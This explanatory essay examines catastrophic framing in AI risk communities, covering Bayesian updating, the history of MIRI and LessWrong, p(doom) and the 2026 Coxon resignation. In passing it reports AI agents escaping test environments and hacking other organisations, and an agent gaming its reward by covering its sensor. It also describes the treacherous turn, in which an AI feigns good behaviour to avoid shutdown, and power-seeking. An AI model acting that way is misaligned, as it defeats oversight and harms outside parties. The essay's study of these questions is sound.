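# Catastrophic framing in AI risk communities and its effect on judgement about existential risk

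## What is catastrophic framing, and when would it distort judgement?

Catastrophic framing means presenting artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through its worst possible outcome, by choice of words, emphasis, story or question. It is common in a set of linked communities that have argued since about 2000 that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently cripple it. The size of that danger is a separate question from whether the framing changes people's estimates of it for reasons other than evidence. The framing could mislead people about a real danger, and people could have reasoned well from what they knew and still fear a danger that is small.

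An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction, since humanity could not recover from either. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, uses the word in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* for AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Misalignment comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned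 in the strict sense but threatens no one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a version of the core argument for AI catastrophe in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals on their own. People will have strong incentives to build them. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, because power is useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six hold is the product of their probabilities. Assigning 80% to every step gives about 26%, and assigning 95% gives about 74%.

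Power-seeking draws much of the criticism. Thorstad grants that power would help agents with many different goals, but doubts that they would therefore pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that there is no satisfactory formal argument yet for the general claim that power is a convergent goal. Thorstad adds that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes near the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and that many of these cases involve very simple systems. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging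 Face, a company that hosts AI models. That failure was more serious but still very far from disempowering humanity, so the step from power being useful to AI systems disempowering humanity remains open to dispute.

### Who the communities are

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. The rationalist community, a wider network around the online forum LessWrong, cares about better reasoning and AI risk. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, is a main funder of work on AI risk. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on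 AI safety. Some of them work on safety at the companies that build the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AI risk communities also include campaign groups such as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat much of the AI risk world as a single community that formed around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They trace how these ideas spread through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Most of these channels developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the researchers who built them left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths too. Members of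 these communities still disagree a good deal about how likely catastrophe is.

### Claim, number and manner

People who complain about "doom" in AI writing may be objecting to a claim, a probability estimate or a way of writing. The claim is that catastrophe is likely. MIRI's *The Problem* says outright that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe.

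A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as rationalist shorthand, and someone with a high p(doom) may be called a "doomer", often with hostility. People often give the figure without a date or condition. MIRI's *The Problem* states its probability of extinction on the condition that there is no aggressive near-term policy response, but people can easily drop that condition when they repeat the figure in conversation.

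Manner is tone, story and emphasis. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) describes a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He could have expressed the same belief in a table of probabilities, and it would have read very differently.

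The claim, the number and the manner can each occur without the others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that the heads of several AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews while continuing development unabated, so a large number need not come with a grim manner or a change of plan. Hendrycks and colleagues tell hypothetical stories of disaster to help readers picture the dangers, but they say that some of their scenarios are more likely than others and that some are mutually incompatible. They justify the exercise as risk management, which involves asking in advance what could go wrong. Keeping the three apart also prevents the common mistake of treating a text's lurid manner as evidence that its claim is false.

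### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Druckman (2001) observed in *Implications of Framing Effects* that the term "framing" had no precise and consistent definition, perhaps because scholars in so many fields used it. Brugman (2025) draws a distinction in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* that clears up most of the confusion here.

An equivalence frame puts the same information in different words or formats. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes a well-known experiment in which people imagine that they have a terrible disease and decide whether to accept a treatment. They accept it more readily when told that its five-year survival rate is 80% than when told that its five-year mortality rate is 20%. An AI example would be "a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe" and "a 90% chance that it does not".

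An emphasis frame stresses some considerations over others, so it changes the information as well as the tone. The way people in AI safety define their field is an example. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares a broad definition, which covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, with the "Catastrophic Conception", which restricts the field mainly or wholly to catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the catastrophic version in many of the field's own documents. The foremost reason given for the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss technical work, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. They prefer the broad definition, partly because the narrow one pushes harms such as bias and loss of privacy to the edge of research and policy. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility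 will reply that it deserves the emphasis, and calling that emphasis a frame does not settle who is right.

Nearly all catastrophic framing is emphasis framing, so a change in people's answers does not by itself show that their judgement was distorted. People who hear different considerations may answer differently because they have learned something. Much of the experimental evidence has the same limitation. Brugman reports a count in which about nine in ten frames in experiments on political framing were emphasis frames.

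Even two equivalent wordings can convey different things. Sher and McKenzie point out that a speaker chooses the wording, and that the choice is itself a clue. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, and suppose speakers are more likely to use wording A when C holds than when it does not:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Then, if the only alternative is wording B, Bayes' rule implies that C is more probable after the listener hears A than after the listener hears B:

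P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose worried AI researchers say "10% chance of catastrophe" 80% of the time and calm ones say it 40% of the time. A listener who initially thought a researcher equally likely to be worried or calm should, after hearing the phrase, think worried twice as likely as calm. If the researcher knows the subject, that worry is some evidence about the risk. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, similarly regard framing effects in general as a sensible reaction to messages that communicate different information.

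This defence is limited, because tone is informative only when the speaker might have chosen a different one. A reader who already knows that MIRI expects extinction learns very little from the grim tone of its next essay. If the tone still raises that reader's estimate of the risk, something else must explain the increase.

### When a changed estimate is a distortion

A change in someone's estimate is a distortion only if it goes beyond what the new information warrants. Odds make this exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and the rule for updating is a multiplication:

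new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and then meets an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to odds of 3 to 19. That is 3 chances in 22, or about 14%. Moving to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 19, more than six times the argument's. If the reader moves to 50% anyway, something besides the strength of the argument must explain the difference, perhaps the quality of the prose or the standing of the speaker. A reader who stays at 5% has given the argument no weight, and that needs explaining just as much.

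The same argument should move different people by very different amounts, so the size of a jump in percentage points reveals little by itself:

| Estimate before | Odds before | Estimate after an argument with likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 3% | 99 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | about 14% | 19 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | about 43% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 75% | 1 |

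Repetition can distort judgement when a reader counts the same argument more than once. Two independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would move a reader who starts at 5% to odds of 9 to 19, or about 32%. One argument that appears in two essays should move the same reader only to 14%. In a community where many writers restate the same few arguments, a reader who treats every essay as fresh evidence will raise their estimate too far, even if each essay is sound. Repeated reassurance would lower it too far in the same way.

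### Why the test is hard to apply

Nobody can check estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI against a record of outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can later count how many were wet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes estimates of p(doom) as subjective assessments with no historical data and no standard method behind them. Growiec and Prettner wanted figures for an economic model, so they took published estimates from PauseAI's website and built a few scenarios to match them. They declined to make predictions.

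The lack of a track record can also bias people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses speakers' reasoning about AI risk, finds six who argue that the absence of a past catastrophe, along with a failure to grasp the danger viscerally, makes people complacent, and two who argue that fiction and culture condition people to fear AI. These are the speakers' opinions, and counting them does not measure how strong either effect is.

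Arguments are also harder to weigh than measurements. An argument's likelihood ratio depends on how often people would meet an equally persuasive argument if the conclusion were false. A reader who has seen clever people argue well for many false conclusions may reasonably assign a ratio close to 1, while a reader who has seen the usual objections fail may reasonably assign 10. If both start at 5%, the first ends up near 5% and the second near 34%. An observer who sees only these final numbers cannot tell whether either reader has made a mistake.

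Delivery also matters, and it usually comes together with the argument. Thorstad quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living human tumours in order to test drugs. The story illustrates how an AI system may pursue a badly specified goal in ways nobody wanted. Thorstad also reports a real, less dramatic example, in which an AI agent was rewarded when it could see few dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The tomato case is evidence because it happened. Readers surely remember the cancer story instead, though it only shows what might follow if a far more capable system failed in the same way, and adds no evidence that one will.

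An event at Harvard University in March 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for extinction risk for about 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% (both figures are midpoints of the answer bands). In odds, that is a rise from 1:1 to 7:3, a factor of about 2.3. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

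A decent argument could justify a rise by a factor of 2.3, but a good speaker with a sympathetic audience might produce the same rise with a poor argument. The study cannot separate these explanations because everyone heard the same talk from the same man. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise, but that figure compares a real upward shift with chance movement, and doesn't measure whether the shift was justified. An experiment could isolate the effect of wording by giving two groups the same argument in different prose. Any systematic gap between the groups would then come from the wording, though it would not show which group had ended up closer to the truth.

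## How did talk of doom become common in these communities?

Most early writers on superintelligence looked forward to it. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, opened a 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, and he mentioned the danger only as a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In autobiographical notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival"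 should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

In the 1990s, people discussed superintelligent machines on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts that had formed in California around the philosopher Max More. One of More's principles for the group was "dynamic optimism". The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, all wrote to the list. In a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky complained that about 150,000 people died every day and argued for creating superintelligence as soon as possible to stop these deaths. He later started his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top level on his scale of how startling a future a person could contemplate calmly.

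Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At the time, he regarded delay as the main danger.

He described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. As a teenager he had believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a superintelligence would find out which and act accordingly, and if nothing is right or wrong, no outcome could be a loss. On that view, caution would only lead to more deaths. Around 2000 he began working out how to build what he called Friendly AI, at first only as a backup in case he was mistaken. This work led him to give up his original plan, because when he asked in technical terms how an AI would come to care about people, he could find no reason why it would do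 so by itself. He came to think of intelligence as a power to steer the world towards some target, without determining what that target is. Over the next few years he concluded that his earlier plan, had it worked, could have destroyed the world.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections years later, to teach readers about admitting mistakes, and they may be tidier than the events. But his surviving early essays do contain the opinions he attributes to his younger self. He believed throughout that superintelligence would arrive fast and determine everything that came after. He changed his mind only about whether the result would be good, and came to fear it as much as he had once hoped for it.

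Bostrom gave the fear an academic vocabulary. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined "existential risk" much as people use the term today and sorted the ways humanity could fail into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". The bangs included nuclear war, engineered disease and a badly programmed superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, someone asks the superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. Although that estimate was high, the paper read like a catalogue, and AI didn't dominate it.

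By 2005 the Singularity Institute had moved to Silicon Valley and taken the risks of AI as its main subject, but it still sounded hopeful in public. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2008 book on global risks had the even-handed title *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Later that year, before most of the communities' current members had joined, Hanson disputed the central premise that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, expected many competing projects to advance together, as firms in an economy usually do.

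### LessWrong, "p(doom)" and the basilisk

Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for better reasoning. For a short time at the start, the site asked users to avoid the subject of superintelligence so that it wouldn't crowd out everything else. The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is from 25 May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler wrote it in a comment under Yudkowsky's post "This Failing Earth". P( ) is the standard notation for a probability, so the phrase was a small joke that put a cartoonish word inside a mathematical symbol. It was useful among people who already knew roughly what they meant by it, but less useful for the outsiders who later picked it up.

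LessWrong had its first scare in July 2010, when a user called Roko described a superintelligence that has good aims and therefore wishes people had built it sooner. It might punish those who had known it was possible but had not helped, because expecting punishment would have pushed them to help. Such a threat can only work on people who have thought of it, so reading the post supposedly put a person in more danger. Readers named the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature whose look kills.

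The obvious objection to Roko's argument is that a superintelligence would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, because punishing people cannot change what they already did. The argument depends on an unusual theory of rational choice, in which an agent keeps to a policy because others could have predicted it, and on people today being able to predict a superintelligence's reasoning in detail. Few readers accepted all of that. But Yudkowsky publicly scolded Roko, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years, and the ban made the story famous. He later explained that he had never believed the argument, but was angry that someone had published an idea they thought was harmful to readers.

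There is little evidence about how Roko's basilisk affected readers. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares about the idea. In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, roughly a fifth of those who answered said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of these said they worry about everything. People chose whether to take the survey, so the fraction is only a rough estimate. The results still suggest that the story, which had no evidence behind it, frightened a minority of readers and didn't bother most of them.

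### Money and a calmer tone

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and did not recommend donating to it. Among other objections, he doubted that its arguments for danger applied to AI used as a tool, which would work out an answer and leave the decision to people. The institute renamed itself MIRI in early 2013, after selling its old name along with the Singularity Summit.

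Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a much wider readership. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI beneficial. The letter emphasized the possible end of disease and poverty, and referred to "pitfalls", whereas Yudkowsky might have written that everyone would die. Scientists concerned about their reputations could sign it without endorsing any forecast of catastrophe, which probably explains much of its mild tone.

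Effective altruists brought much larger sums. Karnofsky had by now changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to lead, became the main funder. It made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2019 it recommended about $2.1 million over two years, and in 2020 a further $7.7 million. Open Philanthropy also funded many other groups, and people could now make a career in AI safety without going through MIRI or sharing its outlook.

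The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, set the tone of these years in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten, higher than for any other single risk, yet he wrote as someone who expected humanity to get through. At MIRI it was still common to see catastrophe as the default outcome, but a newcomer in 2020 could easily have learned about the subject from Ord and come away with a list of useful things to do.

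### The darkening of 2022

In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had made less progress than it had hoped, and that it was looking for alternatives. Meanwhile, AI capabilities were improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown that year that making a language model larger could be enough for it to pick up many new tasks. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

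His "Death With Dignity" post followed on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. Survival was out of reach, he wrote, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, then

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and a project that doubles the odds earns one unit, or bit, of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit. So does raising it from 50% to 67%, though this adds more than a hundred times as much to the probability. The measure therefore gives people with almost no hope the same credit for doubling the odds as people in a much better position. Yudkowsky joked that someone could double humanity's chances from 0% to 0% and still gain a bit.

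The rest of the post is a series of questions and answers, and much of it is advice against behaving badly in despair. Readers who knew only the title would have missed most of this advice. Yudkowsky wrote that dying with dignity doesn't mean giving up, since giving up would not improve the odds. He also wrote that people shouldn't pretend a favourite plan will work just because everyone dies if it doesn't. Someone who does this stops checking the plan against reality, and then does the same with the next problem. He also warned against drastic or unethical acts in the name of saving the world, because in practice they would make survival less likely.

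The April 1 date of Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post left readers unsure how seriously to take it. An imagined reader in the post asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the reader asks which of these worlds to believe in, he tells them to work out what is true. Readers who found the forecast unbearable could dismiss it as a joke, and those who already agreed could see the joke as kindly meant. The supposed announcement of a new strategy for MIRI was a joke, but Yudkowsky almost certainly meant the forecast, given what he had said in November and the reasons he gave, without any joke, two months later in "AGI Ruin".

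Many readers objected to the mood of Yudkowsky's post without disputing that the odds were poor. In one popular comment, a reader swore at the idea of helping humanity die with dignity, whatever the chances. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on computer security and AI risk, replied within days with "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". The phrase comes from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish accepted much of the post's advice, but worried that people who heard the slogan "die with dignity" would stop looking for ways to win.

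Paul Christiano, one of the most respected researchers in the field, disagreed with Yudkowsky about the forecast itself. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In June 2022 he answered "AGI Ruin" with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but wrote that Yudkowsky made confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". Both thought that the first AI able to take over would have to be safe on the first try. They disagreed most about how much researchers could learn from weaker systems before then. Christiano expected them to learn a great deal, while Yudkowsky thought that most of those lessons would fail to carry over.

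In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, through takeover or something else, within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. Most people would find these figures alarming, but in these communities they made him a moderate. In August 2022 Karnofsky considered a scenario in which the most powerful AI arrived soon and was built by methods much like those of the day. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%.

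Yudkowsky's pessimism became the position that others in these communities had to answer, though it was never their agreed view. They came to argue about whether to "die with dignity", a question nobody had needed to debate in 2015.

### Extinction becomes a public subject

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were using conversational AI by the time a stronger model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023. A week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, asking all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter listed several dangers, including propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he wrote that if someone built superhuman AI under anything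 like current conditions, the most likely result was that literally everyone on Earth would die. He called for governments to stop the development of such systems everywhere and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI, the two most-cited computer scientists (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

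The statement made talk of extinction respectable by leaving out nearly everything else. It gave no probability, date, cause or remedy, so Christiano, Yudkowsky and an executive who planned to keep building AI could all agree with it. The signatures showed that many experts took the danger seriously, but not how likely any of them thought it was. Some journalists suspected that the company heads wanted publicity, or rules that would hinder their smaller competitors. That suspicion is less plausible for the professors who signed, since many of them had no product to sell.

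The term "p(doom)" spread to journalists and podcasters in the same year, and by December *The New York Times* was explaining it. Within weeks Isaac King, a LessWrong user, asked the community to stop using it, partly because people who gave a number often meant different outcomes over different periods. Most kept using it. A single number was easy to put in a headline, and giving one had also become a way for people to show that they had thought about AI risk and belonged among others who had.

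MIRI had spent two decades trying to solve the technical problem when, in 2023, it moved its priorities to policy and public communication. It announced the change in January 2024, saying that research would continue on a smaller scale. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The new strategy followed from its pessimism, since an organisation that doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in time can do little except persuade people to stop. The strategy also gave MIRI a different audience. Yudkowsky's readers on LessWrong knew the arguments and could make allowances for his manner, but MIRI was now writing for members of the public who might be meeting the subject for the first time.

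### A mass audience

That audience grew quickly in 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April, and in September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Events in the summer of 2026 also persuaded some people. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. In July more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter urging the US government to develop measures to slow work on increasingly autonomous AI.

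The largest single burst of attention came on the evening of 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and admit to fear in private. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the posts at length.

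According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon, Mills (2026) reported that the resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day. Each appearance on a screen counts as a view, and one person can account for several, so probably considerably fewer people read him. Even so, it is hard to think of anything else from these communities that had spread so widely in a day.

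Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment science. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's reply, in which he wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

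Readers who had assumed that only campaigners talked like this learned something from the reply, because Hubinger knows the research well and had little obvious reason to embarrass his employer. The reply is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since he gave no calculation and had been part of the AI safety community for years before he joined Anthropic. Two colleagues' statements also can't show what most people at the company believe, although Coxon and Hubinger both wrote as if they spoke for many.

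Coxon's claims were also narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He answered the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to make AI products sound powerful by saying that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, though it is difficult to see how accusing OpenAI of recklessness would serve that interest.

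The story lost details as it spread. Coxon had written about what could happen by the end of the decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's 10% covered the ten years to 2036. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, an explainer that ran on local television sites, Brown (2026) wrote that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which might mean either period. Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models low. Maxwell included this in her opening sentence, but it is missing from her headline.

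Within days, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* led with his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months. Amodei wanted companies to improve AI more slowly while safety work caught up, which is far less than the halt MIRI asks for. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours, according to *Dario Is Right* by the commentator Aldo Grech (2026), and two days later President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

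Coxon disliked the old vocabulary and told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", since serious leaders in the industry were on record as saying that human extinction was possible. But he also told CBS that the development of AI didn't look very different from *Terminator*. A newsletter from the technology publication The Information ran under the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

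## What do the founding texts argue, and how do they persuade?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rested much of his argument on two claims about intelligent agents in general. One, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Intelligence makes an agent better at getting what it wants, but doesn't determine what it wants. Yudkowsky had come to the same view years earlier, when he gave up his belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good.

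The other claim is instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's argument also uses. Bostrom argued that nearly every agent would have reason to stay in existence, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems can't prove any after someone switches it off, and it can prove more with a bigger computer.

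These claims alone don't imply a catastrophe. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, and people may never build the dangerous ones. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe also requires that an AI gain a decisive lead over everyone else and that its makers miss the warning signs. He uses the "treacherous turn" to explain how they might miss them. A weak AI with bad goals has reason to behave well, since its makers would otherwise change it or shut it down, and it stops behaving well once they no longer can. If safe and treacherous systems would both pass a safety test, then passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence of safety. But this assumes that the AI is shrewd enough never to reveal its goals by mistake, and that researchers can observe only its behaviour.

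Most people remember the examples better than the argument. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The goal is deliberately silly, so that nobody can suspect the AI of malice. Bostrom argues that asking for exactly a million paperclips would not solve the problem, because the AI could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and would keep turning matter into equipment for checking. The example illustrates both of his claims well, but it is not evidence that engineers will produce such an AI. Bostrom simply gives the AI its goal, and the hard question is whether training would produce one like it.

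Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find a young owl to help them. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. The others think finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look for one. The few who stay behind discover how hard it is to learn to tame owls without one to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. The fable argues that it is hard to learn control without a system to practise on, a point people in the field still disagree about. But its choice of an owl assumes the danger without arguing for it, because readers already know that owls eat small birds, while people dispute whether a superintelligence would be that sort of creature.

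Bostrom's tone is cautious. He warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, and he phrases the title of his chapter on catastrophe as a question, "Is the default outcome doom?"

### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, takes the risk seriously but finds many gaps in the usual case for it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) first argues that "goal-directed" is vague. Only an agent that always does whatever best serves its goal has a reason to seize everything useful. Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees, from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Customers want AI that gets things done, but if the most goal-directed systems tend to wreck their owners' plans, customers have reason to choose less goal-directed ones.

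Grace makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. She writes that taking over the universe would help with her romantic life, but that it is so expensive and hard that it isn't worth considering. A superintelligence would find it easier, but neither Bostrom's general claim nor Grace's example shows whether it would be easy enough to make takeover the best move for most goals.

She also applies the argument to corporations. Their goals differ from humanity's and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who restrain them. Grace answers that the argument should then include this point, so that readers can check whether it distinguishes corporations from AI. It probably does, since a corporation can't think faster than its staff or copy itself overnight, but the revised argument depends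 on facts about AI that the original left out.

Her most original reply is to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. He had argued that if one component, such as boredom, were left out, the best possible future might be a single perfect moment on repeat. Grace points out that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose, because they learn from examples rather than from a list of features. The comparison is limited because anyone can see a missing nose, whereas a system that shares human values and one that only acts as if it does may look the same for a long time.

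Grace considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could conclude that it was overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that earlier work had already answered her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. In one of her scenarios, most economic demand was for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without pursuing goals, but companies have since worked hard to build agents.

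### *AGI Ruin* and the effect of a long list

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with a human range of abilities, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence for granted and refers anyone who doubts them to a different introduction. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a lower standard than many readers assume. He thinks the problem can be solved, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

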